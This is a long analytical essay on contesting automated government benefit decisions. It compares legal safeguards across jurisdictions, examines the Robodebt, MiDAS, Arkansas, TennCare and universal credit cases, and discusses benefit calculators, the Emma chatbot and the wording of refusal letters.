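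These safeguards apply directly to a benefits agency, whereas Article 22(3) of the GDPR covers only contract and consent cases, so on this point the Act gives a claimant a clearer right even though it is the more permissive law. But the right is a general standard, in Kaminski and Urban's terms. The Act sets no deadline for the agency's answer and does not require an independent person to reconsider the decision. Ministers can also change which decisions the safeguards cover by making regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. A claimant who wants an independent decision still needs the ordinary benefits tribunal.

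Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, avoids having to define AI by covering any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement. It expressly includes rules-based systems. Departments must assess a system's likely impact before using it. They must also tell people about the automation, explain decisions to them, and inform them of any existing way to challenge the result. For high-impact systems, a person must make the final decision.

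The directive would cover Ana's program even with an officer involved, while neither European law reliably covers such cases. But it is an internal policy for departments and creates no new right of appeal. It applies only to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, so it excludes many of the older programs that pay benefits. It also does not bind the provinces, which run most social assistance.

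In Australia, a royal commission on an unlawful debt-recovery scheme recommended in 2023 that parliament create a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Under it, people would have a clear route to review, and agencies would publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. This would help greatly with encoding disputes, because experts would not have to wait for a claimant to sue. The government consulted on a framework in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change will require agencies and companies to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decision that computer programs make or substantially support. A job seeker could learn from such a policy that her agency automates cancellations, but she would not learn the reason for her own.

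New Zealand already has a useful right that does not depend on technology. Under the Official Information Act 1982, a person affected by an agency's decision can ask for a written statement of its findings on the facts, the information behind them, and its reasons. The New Zealand Law Society's *Strengthening the rule of law in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025) supports further limits on automated decisions, such as avoiding "black-box algorithms" and requiring human oversight. Neither of these limits would help Ana much, because her program was simple enough for a law student to follow but the office had not disclosed it.

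### Which disputes the law reaches

The table leaves out rights of appeal that exist regardless of how an agency made its decision, except in the American row, which covers the right to a hearing.

| Law | Facts | Application | Encoding | The rule itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15, 16 and 22 | Yes, with a right to correct wrong data | Yes, if solely automated, though benefit claimants depend on national safeguards | Partly, through the right to an explanation | No |
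| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation only | Explanation only | Probably not for hand-written rules | No |
| French law on algorithms | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agency can explain its code | No |
| UK Act of 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly, since the agency reviews its own reading | No |
| US due process | Yes | Yes | In principle, but experts cost too much | Rarely |
| Canada's directive | Explanation only | Explanation only | Explanation and prior assessment | No |
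| Australia's privacy-policy duty | No | No | No | No |
| New Zealand's right to reasons | Reasons only | Reasons only | Only if the reasons reveal the reading | No |

The last column is mostly empty because people rarely have a right to be heard individually on a general rule. Citron recalls two US Supreme Court cases on this point. In 1908 the Court held that Denver had to hear landowners individually before charging them a special tax based on the circumstances of each property. In 1915 it held that the state did not have to hear anyone before an across-the-board tax increase, because hearing everyone affected by such a broad rule would be impractical. People who object to a general rule have to rely on elections or public consultation, or challenge its legality, as Johnson did in England and TouPI did in France.

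That division works as long as the public can see when officials are making a rule. According to Citron, programmers in Colorado changed more than nine hundred rules when they put the state's benefits policy into code. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it, but the programmers thought they were translating the policy, so nobody proposed these changes. Citron argues that if the question about begging amounted to a new rule, the woman staying with her sister should have had a chance to comment on it. To do that, she would have had to hear about the question before it was used to refuse her.

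## What happened when people challenged automated benefit decisions

A claimant can still appeal if she learns of a hidden rule only when an agency uses it against her. If she wins, the agency may correct its program, or it may settle her case and leave the program unchanged. There are enough records of five automated systems, in Australia, Britain and three American states, to tell which happened.

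In these cases, the agencies ran closed software, some of it built by contractors. None was a rules-as-code pilot, and no government had published an official coded version of the law, so it would be unfair to count their failures against the projects in New Zealand or France. The cases are evidence only about whether successfully challenging one of a program's decisions gets the program changed.

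### Robodebt: dividing by 26

The largest of the five was Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated. People on Australian benefits report their earnings each fortnight, and the benefit falls as their earnings rise. The tax office holds a yearly figure for the same wages. From 2015 the Department of Human Services, which then paid benefits, compared the two to find people who had reported too little. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the method, which in simplified form was:

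```
assumed = yearly income in tax records / 26

for each fortnight on benefit:
    if assumed > income the person reported:
        ask the person to disprove the difference
        if they do not: demand repayment
```

Suppose a woman works 13 fortnights of the year at $2,000 each, earning $26,000. She claims benefit for the other 13 and truthfully reports that she earned nothing in them. Suppose also that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200 in that fortnight.

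| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | 2,000 | 0 |
| What the program assumed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | none claimed | 500 |
| Benefit due on the assumed earnings | none claimed | 100 |

The program calculates that she received 400 too much in each of 13 fortnights and must repay 5,200, when she owes nothing. The yearly total and the division are correct. The mistake is to treat an average as evidence of what she earned in a particular fortnight, which is what her benefit legally depends on. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher, said in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that many people on benefits do not have stable earnings all year, and that this had long been common knowledge.

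The scheme also made the accused person disprove the debt. Human Services went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from six years earlier. People who could find them could avoid having their income averaged. In the scheme's last three financial years, the department used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of the debts it calculated.

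*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The automated scheme raised about 20,000 debts a week, as many as staff had raised by hand in a year. The New Daily (2023) gave a lower count of 433,000 people, with more than A$750 million wrongly recovered from 381,000 of them. Terry Carney, a law professor, ruled against the scheme while sitting on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals. He is not a neutral source, but the royal commission later agreed with him about the law.

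### Winning at the tribunal

In 2014, before the scheme began and anyone could appeal, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that the planned averaging was unlawful. The proposal that went to cabinet ministers in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official at Human Services had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services staff during the proposal's preparation.

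Carney heard his first Robodebt appeal two years later, and on 8 March 2017 he set the debt aside. He held that averaged tax data could not prove what anyone had earned in a given fortnight, and directed Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it had legal powers to obtain. A lawyer at Human Services reviewed the ruling, found no error of law that affected it and saw no grounds for an appeal, according to an official summary of the royal commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Human Services continued to use averaged tax data for another 32 months.

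The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Robodebt royal commission counted 431 cases, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the department had used income averaging. The tribunal accepted the method in 114 others. Claimants therefore won about four in five of these cases, and the rulings against them had not considered the parts of the statute that might make averaging unlawful. A minister's interview, the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gives 424 cases rather than 431.

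Losing had little consequence for the department because the tribunal's first tier sat in private and did not publish its reasons. An appeal to the second tier would have been public. Human Services did not appeal the rulings it lost. Social Services began an appeal against one ruling from May 2018, then discontinued it. Earlier internal advice had noted that the appeal would make the question of legality public and undermine the scheme's "whole approach".

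Human Services considered itself free to reject the tribunal's reasoning because some members had decided differently. It did not tell later claimants, or the members hearing their cases, about the rulings it had lost. One person could therefore win and have a debt recalculated while others with the same kind of debt never learned that there were grounds to challenge it. Some people could not reach the tribunal at all. According to Carney, the department deliberately refused or delayed the formal decision that the law required before anyone could seek outside review.

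The Commonwealth Ombudsman could connect these cases, and opened an investigation in January 2017. Officials at Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then supplied it along with a false account of how the scheme had changed since. The Ombudsman reported in April that the scheme was operating within the law, and both departments cited that report to defend the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a second official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading the Ombudsman. In 2018 an outside law firm advised Social Services in a draft that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the firm's invoice but never had the advice finalised.

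### Two court cases and the settlements

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt, and Human Services recalculated it within five days. Deanna Amato filed a similar case in June. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, acted for both women. The royal commission concluded that the government had tried in each case to avoid a judgment on whether averaging was lawful.

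But the court cases forced the government to ask its own lawyers whether it would lose, which hundreds of tribunal rulings had not done. Draft advice in March 2019 gave Masterton good prospects of winning. In September the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on its most important legal questions, concluded that averaging did not comply with the law. The responsible minister heard of this five weeks later. On 19 November he announced that the government would stop raising debts solely from averages, and eight days later the Federal Court made orders in Amato's favour, with the government's agreement. The scheme closed altogether in June 2020.

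Two people with lawyers achieved what more than 400 successful appellants could not. They made much the same arguments, but a Federal Court judgment would have been public, and the government could not have limited its effect to one debt.

The government had to repay or write off A$1.75 billion. A class action settled in 2021 also brought compensation, and about A$112 million of it reached people in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The royal commission then uncovered how much officials had known, and the claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement as too small. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, which Attorney-General Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026, eleven years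 after the first debts. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which makes the average A$3,800.

Australia has since made it harder for departments to lose cases without public notice. The tribunal that replaced the old one in October 2024 can publish important first-tier rulings. It can also refer a fault that affects many people to the minister, the department or an advisory council, and a department has three months to report what it has done. The first such referral concerned another error in allocating wages to fortnights. The department suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly, but the council declined to hold an inquiry. Carney thinks the reforms help individual claimants considerably but doubts that they will catch the next faulty program, because so few wrong decisions reach the tribunal. The tribunal did not detect the unlawful cancellations under the Targeted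 Compliance Framework, for example.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had made a similar averaging error before Robodebt began. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. When an employer's records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped using after finding work. If she didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could record fraud without staff reviewing the case. She then had to repay the benefit, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

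Employers in Michigan report wages by the quarter, but unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each week. If a man earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, then loses his job and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter, his wages total $6,500. Averaged over all 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so he appears to have earned wages while claiming benefits, and his honest claim looks false.

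The error rates for MiDAS come from different groups of cases, and news reports tend to conflate them. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites the state auditor for an error rate of 92 per cent, which covers only the findings that people appealed. Michigan Public (2016) reported a rate of 93 per cent from a state review of findings that the computer had made alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part, and its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the results for the first 14,454.

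| Fraud findings | Share that did not stand |
|---|---|
| Those that people appealed | 92% |
| Those the computer made alone | 93% |
| Those with some staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 | 47.5% |

Findings that involved staff had a much lower error rate, though staff may have handled different kinds of case, and nearly half of their findings were still wrong. Averaged quarterly wages played a part in 72 per cent of the cases where these findings were reversed. Staff probably treated the average as a fact about the claimant, as the research on automation bias would predict.

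In Michigan, appeals corrected individual fraud findings for people who managed to bring them. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes an April 2016 audit in which the state's Auditor General reported that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud. Some people had learned of the accusation too late to appeal. By then the agency had stopped making fraud findings by computer alone, a practice it ended in August 2015 after 22 months. Claimants had begun suing, and a local television station had spent the year reporting on people the system had wrongly accused.

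Compensation took much longer. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process, and the state agreed that year to pay $20 million. MiDAS remained in use after the scandal. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) still listed replacing the old technology as a plan, ten years after the system launched.

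### Home care in Arkansas and Medicaid in Tennessee

In 2016 Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home care a disabled person got through Medicaid. Nurses instead filled in a long questionnaire, and an algorithm used the answers to assign each person to a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32.

Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state. During the litigation, the lawyers learned that a contractor's software had left out diabetes and miscoded cerebral palsy, which had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours. An ordinary appeal was unlikely to find either error. A hearing officer could check whether the nurse had recorded the right answers, and the nurse had, but the software processed those answers incorrectly. To discover this, the lawyers had to question the people responsible for the algorithm.

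The system ended because of how the state adopted it, not because of its coding errors. In 2016, a federal judge ruled that the state's notices did not explain the cuts properly. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court left in place an order that stopped officials from using the algorithm on the people who had sued. A trial judge struck down the whole rule in 2018 because the state had not properly told the public what it was adopting. Citron had argued ten years earlier that courts should treat hidden rules in software as rulemaking, and that kind of argument ended the program for everyone in Arkansas.

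Claimants in Tennessee had trouble even getting a hearing. TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme, introduced a new eligibility system in 2019, built by the consulting firm Deloitte. People who had lost cover brought a class action the following year. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the federal judge Waverly Crenshaw found that the system had failed to load the right data, placed people in the wrong households and made wrong decisions about who qualified. He wrote that getting cover should not take "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering", and held that the state had broken Medicaid law and denied people due process.

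The claimants also objected to TennCare's practice of refusing a hearing to anyone who had not raised a "valid factual dispute". That filter may be sensible when someone just dislikes the income limit, but it works badly when the program is at fault. If the system had assigned a mother's children to another household, she would know that nothing in her life had changed, but she would have to guess what the system had recorded about her family in order to state a factual dispute. The ruling came more than five years after the system's launch.

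### Universal credit

Britain's universal credit has not had a single fault on this scale. *You Reap What You Code* (2023), by the Child Poverty Action Group, a charity that advises claimants, compares the benefit's software with principles of the rule of law and finds breaches of transparency and lawfulness. It focuses on the everyday design of an online benefit. If the claim form has no question about a circumstance that would entitle someone to more money, or a payment notice shows only a total, the claimant may lose out without seeing a decision they could dispute.

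Such a claimant has to notice the shortfall herself, ask the department to reconsider and then appeal. Even if she wins, the form will probably stay as it is. Carney quotes the legal scholar Gráinne McKeever's view that ways of reporting systemic errors back to the British benefits system are "virtually non-existent". The double-payday problem in Danielle Johnson's case led to a general correction, but only after the Court of Appeal ruled on the regulations themselves.

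The department does not publish the source code for universal credit, and the Child Poverty Action Group recommends that it should. Advisers who suspect that the software departs from the regulations currently have to infer this from clients' payments, much as advisers in France do with Cristal.

### Why few appeals do not mean few mistakes

Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 of the faulty Robodebt decisions reached external review. The royal commission's 545 cases, out of 794,000 debts, would put the rate closer to one in 1,500. An official who looked only at the review rate might have thought the scheme almost flawless, because more than 99.9 per cent of its debts were never challenged at the tribunal.

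The number of appeals depends on how many decisions are wrong and also on how many of the people affected manage to appeal. Two invented offices can have the same figures for opposite reasons:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 5,000 |
| Share of people wronged who appeal | 50% | 1% |
| Appeals | 50 | 50 |
| Appeal rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |

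If every appeal succeeds, both offices also report the same reversal rate. Nobody could tell them apart without checking some decisions that no one had appealed.

Robodebt resembled Office B. Anyone who wanted to reach the tribunal first had to go through two internal reviews, one of which had no basis in statute. The people best placed to complain were often those who still had their old payslips, and Human Services could settle their cases by recalculating the debt. The department did not label Robodebt cases, so officials preparing evidence for the royal commission had to search debt files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. Even now, nobody knows how many people lost at internal review or gave up there.

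Reversal rates can also mislead, because people with strong evidence are more likely to appeal. A high rate may therefore reflect a few unusually bad decisions in an otherwise sound system. Michigan is one of the few places that has tested this. The state reviewed the findings its computer had made alone, and the error rate was almost exactly the same as the 92 per cent among appealed findings. The two groups differ somewhat, so the close match may be partly luck, but the early appeals were an accurate warning to the agency about thousands of people who had not appealed. Robodebt's claimants were winning four cases in five, which should have raised the same suspicion.

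### What published code would have revealed

Publishing the code would have helped most in Arkansas, where the software had errors that the people relying on it had not noticed.

| System | What a reader could have found in the code | What the code would not have told them |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The division by 26 | That government lawyers had advised against it |
| MiDAS | The averaging of quarterly wages, and a fraud finding for anyone who didn't reply | That questionnaires were going to unused accounts |
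| Arkansas home care | The missing diabetes condition and the cerebral palsy error | Whether the hours for each group were enough |
| TennCare | Any faulty rule for grouping households | Which families' data had failed to load |
| Universal credit | Conditions in the regulations that the software ignores | Whether claimants understand their notices |

Carney points out that by March 2018 any interested Australian could know that crude automated decision-making lay behind the debts, although the details of the method were still secret. He published his legal objections to averaging that April, but the department kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019. Releasing the code in 2018 would have confirmed what critics were already saying. It might have mattered more in 2015, because a welfare adviser could have run a few clients' payslips through it before the department sent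 hundreds of thousands of letters.

Carney still wants full publication, with a right to see the code on request, though his own history of the scheme is a good argument against relying on transparency alone. The department and its critics knew about the fault, but nobody had the power to make the department act on a ruling against it.

A rules-as-code version might have exposed Robodebt earlier than plain source code would have. If the department had had to link each line to a provision, as in Catala, the programmer who wrote the division by 26 would have had to cite a section that allowed it, and no section did. The programmer could have cited the wrong section, but a reader could then have looked it up. This check would not have caught the missing data in Tennessee or the unread questionnaires in Michigan, since neither problem was in the rules.

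### Medicaid work requirements

American states are now preparing to automate a much larger set of decisions. A federal budget law of July 2025 requires many adults on Medicaid to show either 80 hours a month of work, study or community service, or monthly earnings of at least $580, which is 80 times the federal minimum hourly wage. Exempt groups include parents of young children and people with serious health problems. States must start by 1 January 2027 unless the federal government allows them longer. They must rely on data such as payroll records where possible, so software will have to make or prepare many of the decisions.

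The law lets seasonal workers meet the earnings test with their average earnings over the previous six months. Somebody who earns $2,000 in each of two harvest months and nothing in the other four averages about $667 a month, and so qualifies. If a state's program checked only last month's payroll, it could find no earnings and wrongly conclude that the worker fails the test. That would be the reverse of the mistake in Robodebt, which used an average where the law did not allow one.

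Arkansas introduced a Medicaid work requirement in 2018. People reported their hours through an online portal that closed every night, and more than 18,000 lost their cover within months. Individual appeals did not stop the programme, but a federal judge halted it in *Gresham v. Azar* (2019) because the officials who approved it had not properly considered how many people would lose cover.

Under the 2025 law, if the state cannot match a person to a qualifying record, it sends her a notice, and she then has 30 days to prove that she met the requirement or is exempt. The harvest worker could prove it with six months of payslips, provided she can learn from the notice that the program checked only one month.

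## Legal literacy: do calculators help people know the law?

The harvest worker will think to send six months of payslips only if she knows that the law lets her average her earnings. Knowing that a right exists is one part of legal literacy. The other two are understanding why a rule gives a particular result and being able to argue that the result is wrong.

A calculator can improve one of these without the others. Suppose the heating-grant office puts one on its website, and Ana, who has never heard of the grant, finds it in April. She enters the 2,800 that reached her account in March and learns that her income is over the limit of 1,500. She now knows that the grant exists and, roughly, why she can't have it. But she doesn't know on what grounds she could contest the answer, because the page doesn't mention the other meaning of "monthly income" or the hardship waiver. If she takes the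 answer as final and doesn't apply, she will never receive a refusal that she could appeal.

### Working out the law or looking up the answer

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks legislation can be better when it calls on people to use their own practical reasoning, which is a reason to want more from the law than correct answers. One of his examples is a law that requires motorists to drive at a "reasonable and proper" speed. A driver has to look at the rain and the traffic and decide what speed the law requires.

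Crawford argues in *Rules as code, the rule of law* (2025) that a law is more likely to achieve its purpose if it relies on people's judgement, because a legislature cannot foresee every situation. Such a law also respects people as moral agents and gives them practice in reasoning well. A tenant who reads the words "in hardship" in the heating-grant rule, for example, has to judge whether they describe her. A calculator that leaves out the hardship waiver because software can't compute it shows her only the parts of the law that don't require her judgement.

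The argument works better for driving than for benefits. Drivers already have some sense of what speed is safe, but nobody could work out that an income limit is 1,500 just by thinking about it.

Crawford himself replies that "the ship has sailed", because statutes are now so long and numerous that hardly anyone engages with them in the way Waldron hopes. Officials work from internal guides, and the public learns about legislation, if at all, through automated systems. Since people will rely on these systems anyway, Crawford wants them to be accurate. If parliaments wrote laws in a more code-like form, developers would have fewer gaps to fill with interpretations they have no authority to make.

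Crawford also answers the legal theorist Vincent Chiao, who argues that people need not be able to know the law in advance as long as they can contest it afterwards. She points out that someone who doesn't know a benefit exists never claims it, and so has no decision to contest. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to protect claimants mainly through rights of appeal.

Her defence of official tools is strongest when people need to learn that a right exists. It is weaker when they need to argue that a result is wrong, because the tool comes from the same government whose reading of the law they may need to dispute. The French rulings on housing benefit show that drafting laws more like code would not always prevent such disputes.

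### Disclaimers

Crawford and Janina Boughey surveyed the tools that governments in Australia and the United Kingdom offer for this purpose and found "tens of such systems", on subjects from tax and social security to business licensing. One Australian system works out which social security payments a person can get, and a British one deals with whether someone may import particular goods from the European Union.

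They argue that people are likely to treat the results as the law, although in many common-law countries such information has little or no legal weight. Most of the tools carried a disclaimer. Users who ignore it may rely on a wrong answer at their own risk, while those who take it seriously leave without the information they came for, which makes it hard to say why the government should pay for the tool. Requiring the state to honour its tools' answers would avoid this dilemma, but Crawford doubts that this could work for every tool and concludes that the best course may be to make the tools accurate. She adds that it is unclear how many people use these systems or whether anyone keeps records of the results.

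The dilemma is worst for general warnings. "This is not legal advice" gives Ana no idea what might be wrong. "We count wages on the day they reach your account, so ask us if you were paid twice this month" would give her a reason to call, but the office could write that warning only if somebody there had noticed the problem.

### Emma and the eight-month trip

An answer can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. The American immigration agency launched a chatbot called Emma in 2015, and by 2020 it had answered more than 35 million questions from over 11 million users. Blank and Osofsky (2023), in *Automated Agencies*, imagine a permanent resident who needs to spend eight months abroad looking after a sick relative. She asks Emma whether permanent residents can leave the country for that long, and Emma answers that an absence of less than a year usually does not affect permanent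 resident status.

That is correct, but she may also hope to become a citizen. For that she normally needs five years of continuous residence, and an absence of between six months and a year breaks it unless she can convince the agency that it did not. Emma's answer did include a citizenship link, but it led to a passage about a different requirement, which mentions continuous residence only near the end. She would have to suspect that her question was partly about citizenship to click on it. If she had known this before she left, she could have made a shorter trip or started collecting evidence that her home was still in the United States.

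Blank and Osofsky use the term "simplexity" for cases where a government describes the law in clear and simple terms without pointing out its complexity or making the law itself simpler (*Simplexity*, 2025, a chapter of their later book). According to *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025), their research covered every US federal agency between 2019 and 2023. It found tools that presented unsettled law as unambiguous and left out exceptions. The tax agency has an online assistant that takes users through a series of questions. According to a summary of their findings on Procedurally Taxing, a blog on tax procedure, the assistant asked too few questions, oversimplified the rules and gave some answers that were inconsistent with the law.

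Presenting unsettled law as settled may harm legal literacy more than an ordinary mistake does. People can discover a wrong figure by checking it, but if they are told the law is clear, they have no reason to check and won't think of arguing for a different reading. This adds to the two-tier system that Diver fears, because people with lawyers will still hear about the doubtful points.

Records of a tool's past answers are also hard to find. No federal agency published an archive of changes to its tools' questions and answers, so someone who acted on an answer in March could find different wording in June and have no way to prove what she had read.

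Blank and Osofsky don't regard automated guidance as uniquely bad, and the alternatives are not always available. In early 2022, a taxpayer who phoned the tax agency had about a one-in-nine chance of getting an answer. Blank and Osofsky examined the tools and interviewed officials but not users, so their study shows what answers the tools gave but not what people understood from them.

### Auditing a benefits screener

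Anyone with the rules can often check a benefit calculator's answers. In *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, Escher and Banovic (2020) checked "Do I Qualify?", a website that tells Pennsylvania residents whether they are likely to get any of five benefits. Without access to the site's code, they used census data to generate 68,983 realistic households, used a script to enter each one into the site, and compared the answers with their own encoding of the eligibility rules.

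| Benefit | Eligible according to the website | Eligible according to the researchers' encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised child care | 0 | 3,198 to 4,641 |
| Free or reduced-price school meals | 4,230 | 3,310 |
| Food assistance | 21,071 | 21,568 to 26,945 |

The website rejected every household for child care. But it accepted a family of five for school meals even though its income was $828,500, almost fifteen times the limit.

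Its mistake over food assistance would be harder for a family to spot. In one test household, the parents earned $39,000 between them and their sixteen-year-old son earned $5,000. The income limit for a family of four was $41,200. Pennsylvania's rules exclude the earnings of a schoolchild of that age who lives with a parent, so the family qualified, but the website counted the son's wages and rejected it. When a researcher changed his earnings to zero, the website accepted the family. A mother who tried both versions would wrongly conclude that the rules count her son's wages, and might tell him to give up the job.

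The form also asked whether female household members aged ten or older had had an operation that prevents pregnancy. Escher and Banovic found no rule that made this relevant, and changing the answer did not change the results. As with the conception date on the French form, applicants could easily think that the law required this information.

The ranges in the table show a limit of the method. Escher and Banovic describe eligibility rules as allowing only one interpretation, but they wrote a stricter and a looser version for two benefits, partly because the website didn't ask for all the relevant facts. Some of the smaller differences could therefore reflect their choices. Those choices can't explain the child-care result, because no plausible reading of the rules would exclude all 68,983 households.

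An applicant would struggle to contest any of these answers because a screening tool makes no official decision and leaves no paper trail. To realise that an answer was wrong, she would need to know the full rules, which she was using the tool to avoid learning. The website had a disclaimer, but it looked as authoritative as the official application because it used the same icons and colours. Escher and Banovic did not find out how many people gave up after a wrong answer, and they say more research is needed on whether screeners help or harm applicants.

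### Do calculators lead people to claim?

In a 2016 randomised trial in France, researchers emailed half of 40,000 job seekers a personal link to the benefits simulator Mes Aides. Castell, Gurgand and colleagues (2025) report in *Take-up of Social Benefits* that 67 per cent opened the email, 39 per cent clicked on the link and 18 per cent completed a simulation straight away. Most of those who completed one appeared eligible for at least one benefit.

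Eight months later, about 49 per cent of people in the group that did not get the email were receiving at least one of the benefits. The share was only 0.29 percentage points higher in the group that got it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The millions of simulations later run on Mes Aides therefore show that people were interested in their rights, but not that they went on to claim.

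In a second trial in 2017, the family benefits fund invited job seekers to meet a social worker, in person or by phone, and about a fifth attended. Attending made people 29 per cent more likely to start receiving a new benefit within six months. The meetings increased take-up of family, housing and income benefits, where the social worker could start the application on the spot. They had no clear effect on health benefits, which another agency handled, even though half of attendees had discussed them. They also helped more with benefits with longer application forms. Castell and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was the work of applying, and that lack of information mattered less.

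The contrast between the trials is less certain than it looks from the 29 per cent figure, which covers only people who went to a meeting. The trials also measured benefits in slightly different ways. On the measure common to both, inviting people to a meeting raised the proportion receiving a benefit by 0.68 percentage points, compared with 0.29 for the email, and the researchers can't rule out that the two effects were equal. Simulations on Mes Aides were very cheap, so even a small effect could be worth the cost.

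Information alone has worked elsewhere. Castell and colleagues cite an American trial by Finkelstein and Notowidigdo in which a letter doubled the rate at which poor elderly people enrolled in food assistance, and a letter combined with help applying tripled it.

All these figures measure claiming, which is only indirect evidence of what people know. The French researchers came closest to testing understanding by looking at how often applications succeeded. If the meetings had taught people the rules, fewer of them should have applied for benefits they couldn't get. About 90 per cent of applications from people with no invitation succeeded, and the rate was no better among those invited and slightly worse for family benefits. The meetings got more people to apply but apparently didn't make them better judges of their own eligibility. The email trial had no comparable measure, so it can't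 show whether people who used the calculator understood their results.

### Chatbots

The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) argues that newer public tools that are cheap and available at any hour, in several languages, "may reach those whom conventional provision does not".

A chatbot built on a language model could help Ana in ways that a calculator can't. She could give it her refusal letter and the statute and ask why she was refused. It might point out the other meaning of "monthly income" and the hardship waiver, then help her write the appeal. That would support all three abilities, including arguing, which calculators mostly don't support.

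A chatbot would still have to guess at the reason for the refusal if the office had never published its rule about pay dates. It might also answer the claimant's exact question and miss the one she should have asked, as Emma did with the eight-month trip. A chatbot's performance on a lawyer's test questions is weak evidence of how well it would help a claimant, who has to supply the right facts herself and recognise which part of the answer matters.

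The most useful evidence would show what people can do after using a tool. Researchers could give volunteers a refusal letter like Ana's and let some use a calculator, some a chatbot and some neither. They could then ask each person whether any other help was available, why the office had refused, and what grounds there were for an appeal. The trials and audits described here don't provide this evidence. Even if people using a chatbot answered every question well, they might be no better at handling their next dispute if they had let it do the reasoning that Waldron wants them to practise.

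### Reading code on other people's behalf

Publishing the code behind a calculator would help few claimants directly, because most can't read it. Most people don't read statutes either, but they still benefit when an adviser or a journalist does.

The Pennsylvania audit shows what such readers can achieve. A family with one strange result can't tell what caused it, but Escher and Banovic had thousands of examples and could identify which provision the website had got wrong and who was likely to lose by it. They found, for instance, that it wrongly rejected grandparents who could have received cash assistance for grandchildren they were raising. Grandparents in that position already have Facebook groups, where they could spread the news and press for a correction together.

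With the source code, the researchers could have checked far more cases and read each rule line by line. A review of Blank and Osofsky's book in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Notice & Comment, argues that agencies should publish the code and outputs of all their automated guidance, with a record of every change. It cites Direct File, a US government program for filing tax returns, whose code is now almost entirely public.

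This kind of help requires enough people to give it, and the Nuffield Foundation says Britain's legal aid and advice sector is short of capacity. An audit also goes out of date when the rules change. Advisers tend to miss the people who need them most. Castell and colleagues estimate that a meeting raised the chance of getting an income benefit by 7 percentage points among people who came, and would have raised it by 19 points among those who stayed away. A researcher who found the fault in the heating-grant program's income line would still have to reach Ana, or persuade the office to write to everyone it had refused.

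## Design choices that keep decisions open to challenge

The office already writes to everyone it refuses, so the refusal letter is a cheap place to reveal a hidden rule. Ana's letter could be as short as this:

> We have refused your heating grant for March because your income is too high. You may ask for a review within one month.

Ana earns 1,400 and the limit is 1,500, so she may suspect a mistake. But she would have to guess whether her employer had reported the wrong wage, the office had added her brother's income, or something else had happened. The office could instead send her this:

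> We have refused your heating grant for March only because your income was above the limit of 1,500 (Heating Grant Act, section 1). We counted 2,800: 1,400 that you received on 1 March and 1,400 that you received on 31 March. The Act does not say whether wages belong to the month in which you earn them or the month in which you receive them. We use the date you receive them (office manual, paragraph 12). If we used the month in which you earned them, your income would be 1,400 and we would pay you 60. Your brother stays three nights a week, but an officer decided that you still live alone because your brother has his own home and does not share your bills. We may ignore the income limit if you are in hardship. Nobody has considered this yet, but you can ask us to by telling us why you cannot afford to heat your home. You have until 15 May to challenge this decision by phone, in writing or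 at any office. The person who reviews it does not have to follow our manual or the computer's result. If you still disagree, you can appeal to the tribunal, which is independent of us. The advice centre can help you for free. We used version 7 of the rules, in force from 1 January.

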